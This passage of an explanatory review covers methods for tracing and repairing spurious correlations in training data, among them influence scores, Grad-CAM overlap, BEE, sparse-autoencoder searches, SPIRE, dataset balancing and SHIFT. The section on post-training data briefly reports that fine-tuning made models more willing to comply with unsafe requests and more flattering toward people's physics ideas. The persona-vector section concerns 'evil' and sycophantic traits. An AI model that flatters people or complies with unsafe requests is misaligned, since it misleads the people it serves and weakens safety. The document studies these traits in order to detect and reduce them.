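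In a small user study, nine graduate students looked for words that the researchers had planted in film reviews. They found 3.7 percent of the words using influential training examples, 31.6 percent using highlighted test reviews and 47.0 percent, still less than half, using the combined method. The low figure for training examples fits the earlier study by Adebayo's team, in which such examples didn't help people reject a spurious model.

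### Changing the data and watching the model

Influence scores only estimate what would happen if the training data were different. A stronger test is to change the data, retrain the model and see whether its reliance on the suspected bias changes.

In *Attention IoU*, Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) traced biases to the training data in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "blond hair", "wavy hair" and "male". Their "attention maps" are Grad-CAM heatmaps from ResNet-50, an image network that isn't a transformer, so their results don't directly test attention weights or attention flow.

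Their score measures how much two heatmaps overlap. They rescale each map to sum to 1, multiply the maps cell by cell, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared values in the average of the two maps. Identical maps score 1 and maps with no overlap score 0. For example, the two-cell maps (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) score 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

The first test of the score used the Waterbirds images, where the bias could be controlled. As the share of training images that showed a bird on a matching background rose from 50 to 100 percent, the overlap between the heatmap and the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and worst-group accuracy fell from 81 to 21 percent.

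In CelebA, the model's predictions for blond hair and wavy hair correlated about equally with its predictions for "male" (0.34 and 0.37, ignoring the sign), but the blond hair heatmap overlapped more with the "male" heatmap (0.72 against 0.65). Serianni and colleagues then drew new training sets of constant size, varying the correlation between the hair label and "male" from −0.5 to −0.1. The overlap changed with the label correlation for wavy hair (rank correlation about 0.78) but hardly changed for blond hair (rank correlation close to zero).

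They suggest that blond hair has a hidden confounder, an unlabelled feature connected with both blond hair and gender. If so, balancing the dataset by gender might not remove the bias. But the heatmaps for blond and wavy hair differed mainly around the eyes, and a model might use that region because eyebrow colour is evidence of hair colour, rather than because of a bias. The overlap would then stay high however many blond men the dataset contained.

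Overlapping heatmaps don't establish that a model uses one attribute to predict another, because the evidence for both may be in the same part of the face. Serianni and colleagues found an overlap of 0.86 between the heatmaps for "eyeglasses" and "male" because the evidence for both labels was near the eyes. When they trained a model to recognise men using only photographs of people with glasses, it relied mainly on the mouth. For blond hair, a test that recoloured only the eyebrows or only the hair would show more than the overlap does.

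### Searching the trained weights

Another approach looks at what fine-tuning did to the model's weights, so it doesn't need test examples in which the cue misleads the model. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, call their version BEE. It uses a pretrained model such as CLIP, which represents images and phrases as vectors in the same space:

1. Add a simple classifier with one weight vector per class, and start each vector at CLIP's vector for the class name.
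2. Train the classifier on the labelled images. Each weight vector drifts away from the class name and towards whatever helps to predict the label.
3. Extract phrases from captions of the training images and remove those that are related to any class.
4. For each class, rank the remaining phrases by how much closer they are to its weights than to those of the least similar class.

On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, "firemen" ranked highly for the class "fire truck". To test such cues, the researchers generated 1,000 images for each of several descriptions and classified them with a fine-tuned CLIP model:

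| Image | Correct class | Class suggested by the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | 100.0% | 0.0% (fire truck) |
| Peafowl with firemen | 5.3% | 93.4% (fire truck) |
| Bernese mountain dog | 99.8% | 0.0% (American lobster) |
| Bernese mountain dog with shrimp and pasta | 10.6% | 37.2% (American lobster) |

The firemen result is striking because the model nearly always predicted a fire truck that wasn't there. The shrimp result is less clear. The model classified about half of the images as neither dog nor lobster, so the extra food may just have interfered with the classification. Testing a neutral object instead would show how much of the drop any added object would cause.

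BEE also found a cue in medical notes about chest X-rays, where the phrase "chest examination" pointed towards "no finding". When the researchers added the phrase to every note, the classifier correctly identified 2.2 percent fewer of the notes that reported a finding. The drop is small, but each extra error is a missed illness.

The method can only find cues that appear among its candidate phrases. It may miss a rare cue because it keeps only the 256 top-ranked keywords of each length it extracts, and it will miss a visual cue that the captions don't mention. The filter for class-related phrases is also imperfect. For offensive online comments, BEE listed "hate" and "troll" as spurious, although both could be real evidence that a comment is offensive.

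### Searching a corpus for concepts

Sparse autoencoders let researchers count concepts instead of words. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a language model's internal vector for each token into a long list of feature values, most of them zero. Many features correspond to a concept people can name, such as mentions of dogs.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, had a language model read each document and recorded which of about 61,500 labelled features became active. They then used a normalised form of pointwise mutual information (PMI) to look for pairs of features that often occurred together, ignoring pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet", because those links are expected. As a test, they hid ten artificial texts, including Croatian texts full of emojis and explanations of baseball in slang, among 990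 ordinary ones. The feature search recovered the planted links. A language model asked to find correlations succeeded only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts.

They also searched 10,000 examples from the fine-tuning data of Tulu-3, an open language model. Features for mathematics and lists in the prompts appeared together with a feature for "hope" in the responses, because many answers to maths problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". The dataset's creators had asked for this sentence as part of the answer format.

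Jiang and colleagues then tested whether Tulu-3 had learned the link. It produced the sentence when given new maths problems, especially ones with several parts and a named character, and sometimes when given coding questions with the same features. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same pretrained base but different fine-tuning, never produced it, so the fine-tuning data is the likely source. The researchers did not need to suspect the sentence in advance to find this.

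The search can still miss biases because it depends on the features the autoencoder learned. The company that supplied this autoencoder had removed many harmful features, which could hide the biases a developer is looking for. A person also has to read the surviving pairs and decide which ones matter.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tested more systematically whether such a search predicts what a model will learn. They used Dolci, a dataset that pairs a preferred and a rejected response to each prompt, and looked for groups of features that were more common in one kind of response than the other. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data and measured how its responses changed. The predictions explained 90 percent of the variation in these changes for patterns across the whole dataset, but 58 percent for patterns tied to particular kinds of prompt,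 perhaps because each kind often made up only about 0.1 percent of the data.

One prediction was that the data would teach the model to comply with unsafe requests, and safety tests after training confirmed it. Another was that the model would flatter people more when they proposed ideas about physics.

### Flagging examples that strengthen a trait

A developer who already knows which trait to look for can search for it directly. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal space that corresponds to a trait, such as being "evil" or sycophantic. Kowal and colleagues compared three ways of using one to score training examples:

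- **Vector filter** measures how strongly the training response points in the trait's direction.
- **Projection difference** subtracts the value for the response the model would have given anyway. An example that matches what the model already does then scores low.
- **Concept Influence** uses the influence formula, but replaces the behaviour φ with the activity along the trait's direction.

For 1,000 examples, these took 57, 142 and 1,170 seconds. Ordinary influence functions took 1,161 seconds.

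To test the scores, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on datasets that were half harmless and half harmful, removed the highest-scored examples and retrained the model. Concept Influence gave the best results throughout. The faster methods worked well when the harmful examples resembled the behaviour in question, as with bad medical advice and the "evil" trait. With flawed solutions to maths problems, the vector filter sometimes failed completely. Wrong calculations don't resemble the "evil" trait, even if training on many of them makes a model behave worse in other conversations.

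Another test used OASST1, a real collection of human-written conversations. Training on all of it raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5 percent that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction score and an "evil" score of 0.8. The faults were small to begin with, so this is weaker evidence than the tests with planted data.

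### Did the bias start in fine-tuning?

Finding examples that strengthen a bias doesn't show that they created it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted persona vectors from early stages of pretraining and found that they could still steer the finished model. A trait that fine-tuning examples seem to teach may therefore have been available long before fine-tuning, and the examples may only have strengthened it.

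A bias can also come from an earlier round of fine-tuning. Bhalla and colleagues removed examples of questionable fan fiction from their preference data, but training still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. When they searched the data from the previous stage, they found a much larger group of similar examples.

Networks trained on ImageNet without CLIP's pretraining made the same kind of mistake when shown BEE's ImageNet cues. With firemen in the picture, a ResNet-50 recognised only 30.1 percent of the peafowl, although a newer transformer still recognised 81.5 percent. Păduraru and colleagues conclude that these cues come mainly from ImageNet, but they acknowledge that formally separating ImageNet's influence from that of CLIP's pretraining remains an open problem.

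A controlled comparison also has to account for chance. Before swapping two models' fine-tuning data, Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each model several times, changing only the random settings, to measure how much its biases varied by chance. They used OLMo-7B and T5-11B because this test requires a public pretrained model, public fine-tuning data and a public training recipe. Fine-tuning consistently increased T5's biases, but it increased some of OLMo's and decreased others.

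To trace the emoji's effect, a developer could fine-tune several copies of RoBERTa on the same tweets with every emoji deleted, then add smiling emojis to test tweets. If the emojis still pushed predictions towards "positive", the effect would have to come from what RoBERTa learned about emojis in pretraining, combined with what it learned about similar words from the tweets.

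## Does changing the dataset remove the bias?

Changing the dataset can make a model rely much less on a cue, but some reliance often remains, and the model may rely more on a different cue. Repairs have worked best when researchers targeted one known cue. When researchers tried to balance thousands of words at once, most of the retrained models were still biased.

### Repairing the emoji tweets

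In the earlier example, 40 percent of the 10,000 training tweets are positive, but 180 of the 200 tweets with a smiling emoji are positive. To stop the emoji from predicting the label, a developer needs about 40 percent of the emoji tweets to be positive too.

If 180 tweets are to make up 40 percent of the total, the total has to be 180/0.4 = 450. The developer therefore needs 250 more emoji tweets, none of them positive. (These additions lower the positive share of the whole dataset to 39 percent, so an exact match takes 262.) There are several other ways to repair the data:

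| Repair | What the developer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Collect counterexamples | Finds 250 new non-positive tweets with the emoji | Such tweets may be rare or unusual |
| Remove examples | Keeps the 20 non-positive tweets but only 13 of the 180 positive ones | Training loses 167 tweets |
| Reweight | Counts each of the 20 non-positive tweets 13.5 times | The model still sees only 20 different tweets |
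| Mask the cue | Deletes the emoji from all 200 tweets | Associations from pretraining remain |
| Add edited copies | Copies 250 non-positive tweets and adds the emoji to the copies | The edit can become a new cue |

The developer could also delete the emoji from every tweet the finished classifier receives. This would guarantee that the emoji has no effect, but it would discard useful evidence.

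Balancing the emoji doesn't balance its combinations with other features. Suppose 150 of the 450 emoji tweets also contain an exclamation mark, and 135 of those are positive. Only 45 of the other 300 are positive. The emoji alone no longer predicts the label, but a tweet with both the emoji and an exclamation mark is still positive 90 percent of the time. A model that learns this combination will misclassify an angry tweet that contains both.

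The new tweets can also introduce new patterns. If all 250 are complaints to the same airline, the model may learn that the emoji is negative when it appears with the airline's name.

### From tennis rackets to a retrained model

In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) carried out the whole process, from finding a cue to testing the retrained model. They tested their method, SPIRE, mainly on COCO, a set of everyday photographs in which the objects are outlined. A model trained on COCO detected 86.6 percent of tennis rackets in pictures with a person, but only 41.2 percent in pictures without one.

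To find such patterns, they covered one object with a grey box and checked whether the model still recognised another. In images that contained both people and a racket, hiding the people changed the model's prediction about the racket 63 percent of the time. They repeated this for about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 pairs where the prediction changed at least 40 percent of the time. The average across all pairs was 10 percent, so the strangeness of a grey box is unlikely to explain the changes in these 29 pairs.

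Counting labels would not have revealed some of the 29. For example, the model used people to recognise toothbrushes, even though people were no more common in toothbrush pictures than in all pictures (54 percent in both). In a separate test of 13 object pairs, the models showed little sign of relying on the second object in five pairs, even when the training data strongly linked the two.

SPIRE is evidence for testing a model by editing images, not for relying on heatmaps. In one of its examples, a gradient heatmap suggests that the model isn't using the person to detect a racket, but the model fails to detect the racket when the person is removed from the image.

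#### Choosing which images to add

SPIRE tries to make the two objects independent without creating a new cue. The paper illustrates this with a simplified dataset of 200 images, which it compares with an older method that removes one of the two objects at random from each image:

| Image contains | Original | With SPIRE's additions | With random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 90 |
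| Racket only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Person only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Neither | 90 | 90 | 110 |

From the images with both a person and a racket, SPIRE makes 40 copies with the person removed and 40 with the racket removed. From the images with neither, it makes 40 copies with a person pasted in and 40 with a racket pasted in. Rackets then appear in half of the images with people and half of those without. After random removal, they still appear in 62 percent of the images with people and 33 percent of those without.

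The simpler edit of covering only the people in images with both objects could teach the model that grey boxes mean rackets, because every grey box would appear in an image with a racket. SPIRE avoids this because half of its grey boxes cover people and half cover rackets. A developer who adds emojis to tweets could make the same mistake by always putting the emoji after the full stop of a complaint.

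SPIRE can't always avoid creating new cues. If the two objects rarely appear together, it has to add objects to make images with both and remove objects to make images with neither. Every image with a pasted object then contains the object the model is meant to recognise, and no image with a grey box from a removal does.

#### Results

The main measure was average precision, which is higher when a model finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. "Balanced" results give equal weight to images with and without the spurious object. UnRel and SpatialSense are other datasets that show objects in unusual settings.

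| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, balanced | 46.2 | 47.3 |
| COCO, ordinary | 64.1 | 63.7 |
| UnRel | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| SpatialSense | 20.3 | 20.7 |
| Runways and streets, balanced | 48.9 | 83.2 |
| Runways and streets, ordinary | 95.0 | 92.8 |

On COCO, the repair lowered the model's reliance on the 29 patterns, but most of it remained. On average, the gap in detection between images with and without the spurious object shrank by only 14 percent, and the gap in false alarms shrank by 28 percent. Plumb and colleagues repaired all the patterns at once and retrained only the last layer of the network, which had worked better in their earlier tests than retraining the whole network.

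The repair worked much better in the runway test, where the model used a single cue, aeroplanes, to tell runways from streets. The researchers couldn't edit a runway into a street, so they removed aeroplanes from every image that had them and added them to all the others. Grey boxes then predicted runways as accurately as the aeroplanes had. The retrained model still did well on unedited photographs, perhaps because these contain no grey boxes.

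### Can balancing remove every spurious correlation?

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that no amount of balancing will remove all spurious correlations and still leave a useful dataset. They give a tiny example of sentiment data:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

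Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can get every example right by memorising the word pairs. It may then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

To balance word pairs as well, a developer would need a negative "very good" for every positive one, and the labels would then be impossible to predict. In general, if the developer balances every combination of words up to the length of the longest text, a model has nothing left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether there is a useful middle ground.

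They also argue that many of these correlations are worth learning. "Amazing" usually signals praise, and a reader with no other information should assume that it does. They would add examples of negation and sarcasm instead of balancing "amazing", so that the model learns when the usual meaning doesn't apply.

Another proposal is to let models decline to answer. A sentiment classifier was given an ambiguous sentence saying that a film was, to the writer's "great surprise", different from what they had expected. The model called the sentence positive with 99.99 percent confidence, and three attribution methods all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. A model that can only answer "positive" or "negative" has to guess in such cases, and it may base its guess on a spurious cue.

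This argument doesn't rule out repairing a single cue. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and help models generalise. They also make an exception for social biases, such as the link between a profession and a gender, which developers have good reason to stop a model from learning.

### What happens after rebalancing thousands of words?

In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) tested balancing on a large scale. They used tasks in which no single word should decide the label, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. In SNLI, a dataset for this task, 2,368 of the 2,381 training examples with the word "nobody" had the label "contradiction".

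They gave each training example a weight, chosen so that thousands of words would be linked as evenly as possible to all the labels. The method worked on three of the four datasets they tried. The table shows how far the labels were from balanced, on average, for single words and for a sample of 200 word pairs (lower is better):

| Dataset | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
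|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI (questions and possible answers) | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP (pairs of similar questions) | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

Balancing the single words made the word pairs less balanced in every dataset, so a model could relearn the bias through pairs, much as in the "very good" example.

The researchers then retrained RoBERTa-large three times on each reweighted dataset. To test for bias, they checked whether the models were more accurate when a word appeared with its usual label than when it appeared with another. The models were still biased in this way on SNLI and QQP. The highest p-values were 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ for SNLI and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for QQP, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The reweighted models showed no clear bias on QNLI, where the evidence of bias was already weak before reweighting.

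Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because smaller networks trained from scratch on the reweighted data were biased on all three datasets. Another possible cause is a lack of variety in the data. To balance "nobody" across the three labels, the 13 exceptions would each need, on average, about 364 times the weight of a contradiction, but the model would still have only 13 examples from which to learn what "nobody" means in other contexts.

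Serrano (2024), in *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, repeats the team's conclusion that reducing bias isn't purely a matter of fixing data. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that reweighting existing examples may not be enough. It doesn't show what would happen if a developer collected thousands of new sentences with "nobody". The p-values don't show how large the remaining bias was, because even a small difference can produce a tiny p-value in a large test set.

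### When the model switches to another cue

A repair can remove one bias and strengthen another. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, planted two cues in each of six datasets and trained BERT to avoid only one of them. The other cue stood for a bias the developer doesn't know about.

One of their methods gave less weight to examples in which the known cue predicted the label. In the table, 0.5 means a cue had no influence on the model's predictions, and 1 means the predictions always followed it. The last column gives accuracy on examples with neither cue.

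| Task | Known cue, before and after | Hidden cue, before and after | Accuracy (%), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 0.99, 0.50 | 0.53, 0.59 | 94.5, 94.0 |
| Tell synonyms from antonyms | 0.90, 0.49 | 0.75, 1.00 | 67.6, 67.1 |
| Follow "and" and "or" | 0.85, 0.49 | 0.64, 0.90 | 100.0, 99.7 |
| Work out what a pronoun refers to | 0.92, 0.47 | 0.73, 1.00 | 50.2, 51.1 |

After each of the four repairs, the model relied more on the hidden cue and was not noticeably better at the task. A developer who tested only the known cue would have thought that all four repairs had succeeded.

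Models don't always switch to the hidden cue. Another method, which makes the model less confident on biased examples, reduced reliance on the hidden cue in three of the six tasks, though it often left more reliance on the known one. When the number task had only one planted cue, reweighting raised accuracy on examples without the cue from 86.7 to 95.5 percent. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that these repairs can work if the model can learn the real task. The pronoun task was too hard for BERT, so it could only guess without the cues.

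They also found that deleting all the biased examples works worst when the cue is common, because little training data remains. For the emoji, deletion would remove only 200 of the 10,000 tweets.

### Repairs that change the model

Some datasets contain no counterexamples, so reweighting can't balance them. If every nurse in the training data is a woman, there are no male nurses to give more weight to. A developer who can't collect new examples can instead change how the model learns, or remove features from it after training.

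#### Teaching a model where to attend

*Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) trained BERT to attend to words that people considered important. In one example, the first sentence says that a dog is swimming and the second that it is sleeping in its bed. The human explanation was that a dog can't sleep while it swims, so the target gives a quarter of the attention to "swims", a quarter to "sleeping", and a quarter to "dog" in each sentence.

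During training, the model pays a penalty equal to the squared difference between its attention and this target. Penalising three heads in the last layer worked best. The results, averaged over 25 training runs, were:

| Test set | Ordinary BERT (%) | With attention supervision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 |
| SNLI, harder examples | 79.36 | 80.15 |
| HANS (misleading sentence structure) | 56.83 | 58.42 |
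| ANLI (deliberately difficult examples) | 31.81 | 31.41 |

When the researchers shuffled the attention targets, accuracy on SNLI fell to 89.50 percent, so the improvement depended on the content of the explanations. But the improvement in accuracy was small compared with the change in attention. With three supervised heads, the share of attention on nouns rose from 28 to 44 percent, and the share on punctuation fell from 14 to 8 percent.

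In *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, Lee, Payani and Chau (2024) got much larger improvements on images. They showed people heatmaps of bird photographs and asked whether the highlight was mainly on the bird. They then retrained the model to keep the heatmaps people approved and move away from those they rejected. The model wasn't a transformer, and the heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, so "attention" here doesn't mean attention weights.

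On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy was as follows:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 28.4 |
| More training, with no guidance | 22.5 |
| More weight on examples the original model got wrong | 46.9 |
| Best of seven methods that need no human annotation | 61.7 |
| Boxes drawn around the birds | 66.4 |
| Yes-no answers | 72.3 |
| Yes-no answers, with irrelevant neurons removed | 76.0 |

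The yes-no method reached about 70 percent with answers for only about a tenth of the images. Preserving good heatmaps helped more than rejecting bad ones. Using only the approved heatmaps gave 67.4 percent, and using only the rejected ones gave 46.6 percent. Lee and colleagues don't compare their method with balancing the images by background, so their results don't show that a developer who already knows the cue should use heatmaps.

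#### Removing features from a classifier

SHIFT removes unwanted features using sparse autoencoders. Marks and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Sparse Feature Circuits* on short biographies of professors and nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so predicting gender would match the labels as well as predicting profession.

SHIFT works as follows:

1. Find the autoencoder features that most affect the classifier's accuracy on the training data. There were 67 in this test.
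2. Read texts that strongly activate each feature, and judge whether the feature is relevant to the task.
3. Switch off the irrelevant features. The researchers switched off 55, including some for language associated with women.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data without those features.

They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the last column, 50 percent would mean the predictions were unrelated to gender.

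| Classifier | Correct profession (%) | Worst group (%) | Prediction matches gender (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 24.4 | 87.4 |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 |
| Retrained without those features | 93.1 | 89.0 | 52.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 91.9 | 49.4 |

SHIFT did almost as well as training on balanced data, although the repair used no biographies of male nurses or female professors. The researchers also didn't need to name gender as the bias in advance, because they judged each feature by its relevance to the profession. When they tried the method on individual neurons, they couldn't interpret the neurons well enough to decide which to remove.

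The classifier used a small language model with 70 million parameters, and the method needs autoencoders trained for whichever model it is applied to. A person may also misjudge a feature or miss a bias that the autoencoder doesn't represent.

Several later projects have used the biographies to compare autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated SHIFT, and *SAEBench* (2025) made it part of a larger benchmark. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used the same test for combinations of autoencoders. These versions can choose the features with a second classifier trained to recognise the spurious signal, such as gender. The test is then easy to repeat, but it no longer measures whether SHIFT can remove a bias that nobody has identified.

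*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) also replaced human judgement with an automatic choice, and found that switching off features produced most of the improvement. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method that needs fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT, though a person still picks out the features connected with gender.

### Why a cleaner heatmap doesn't prove a repair

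If a developer trains a model to produce cleaner heatmaps, the heatmaps will probably improve whether or not the model stops using the cue. Because information mixes between positions, a model that is penalized for attending to a smiling emoji in the last layer could get the same information by attending to a word such as "flight". Attention flow could show this indirect route, but not whether the information still affects the label.

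A heatmap can also stay the same after a successful repair. Suppose a developer retrains only the classifier on top of a transformer, much as Plumb and colleagues retrained only the last layer of their network. None of the attention weights change, so every flow score stays the same, even if the classifier's output no longer depends on the emoji.

Looking for traces of the cue inside the model has a similar problem. Ren and Xiong cite evidence that some repairs leave more information about a bias in a model's internal vectors. But as Ravichander and colleagues point out, a model doesn't necessarily use all the information in its vectors, so only its behaviour can show whether it still relies on the cue.

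### How to tell whether a repair worked

A developer who has repaired the emoji classifier should first check its worst-group accuracy. They could divide the test tweets into six groups, by label (negative, neutral or positive) and by whether the emoji is present. If the test tweets resemble the original training data, only about two in 1,000 will contain the emoji without being positive, so the developer will have to collect more of these. Plumb and colleagues searched for extra photographs to get at least 30 in each group. Even with 30 examples, an accuracy of 80 percent has a standard error of about 7 points.

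The developer should also measure the flip rate, the share of predictions that change when they edit only the cue. For example, they could add the emoji to 500 non-positive tweets. If 150 turned positive before the repair and 25 do afterwards, the flip rate has fallen from 30 to 5 percent. These edits should differ from those used in training, because the model may have learned to ignore only that kind of edit. If the training copies always had the emoji at the end, the developer should also test tweets with it at the beginning.

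A smaller gap between groups or a lower flip rate is not enough without good accuracy. If accuracy is 90 percent on one group and 60 percent on another, lowering the first to 60 percent closes the gap without helping anyone. A classifier that labels every tweet "negative" has a flip rate of zero. The developer therefore also needs to report accuracy on ordinary tweets and on each group.

To look for new cues, they can repeat the label counts on the edited dataset, including counts for pairs of words. They can also test the emoji with an exclamation mark, other emojis, and any word that was common in the new tweets. These checks will still miss some cues, so a test set from a different source is also useful.

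The developer should train several copies of both the original and the repaired model, because chance can make a repair look better or worse than it is. In the runway test, the improvement averaged 34 points over 16 runs, with a standard deviation of 7. On COCO, it averaged 1.1 points over eight runs, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the improvement was small but fairly consistent.

To find out whether attention flow contributed anything, the developer needs to compare the repair with others that don't use attributions. One team could choose which tweets to add by looking at flow scores, and another by counting labels, with equal time and equal numbers of new tweets. The developer could train a third model with 250 random tweets added, and a fourth with more weight on the examples the original classifier got wrong. If the flow team raised worst-group accuracy from 60 to 75 percent and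 the counting team raised it to 74, the new data would have helped, but using attention flow to choose it would have added only one percentage point over counting labels.
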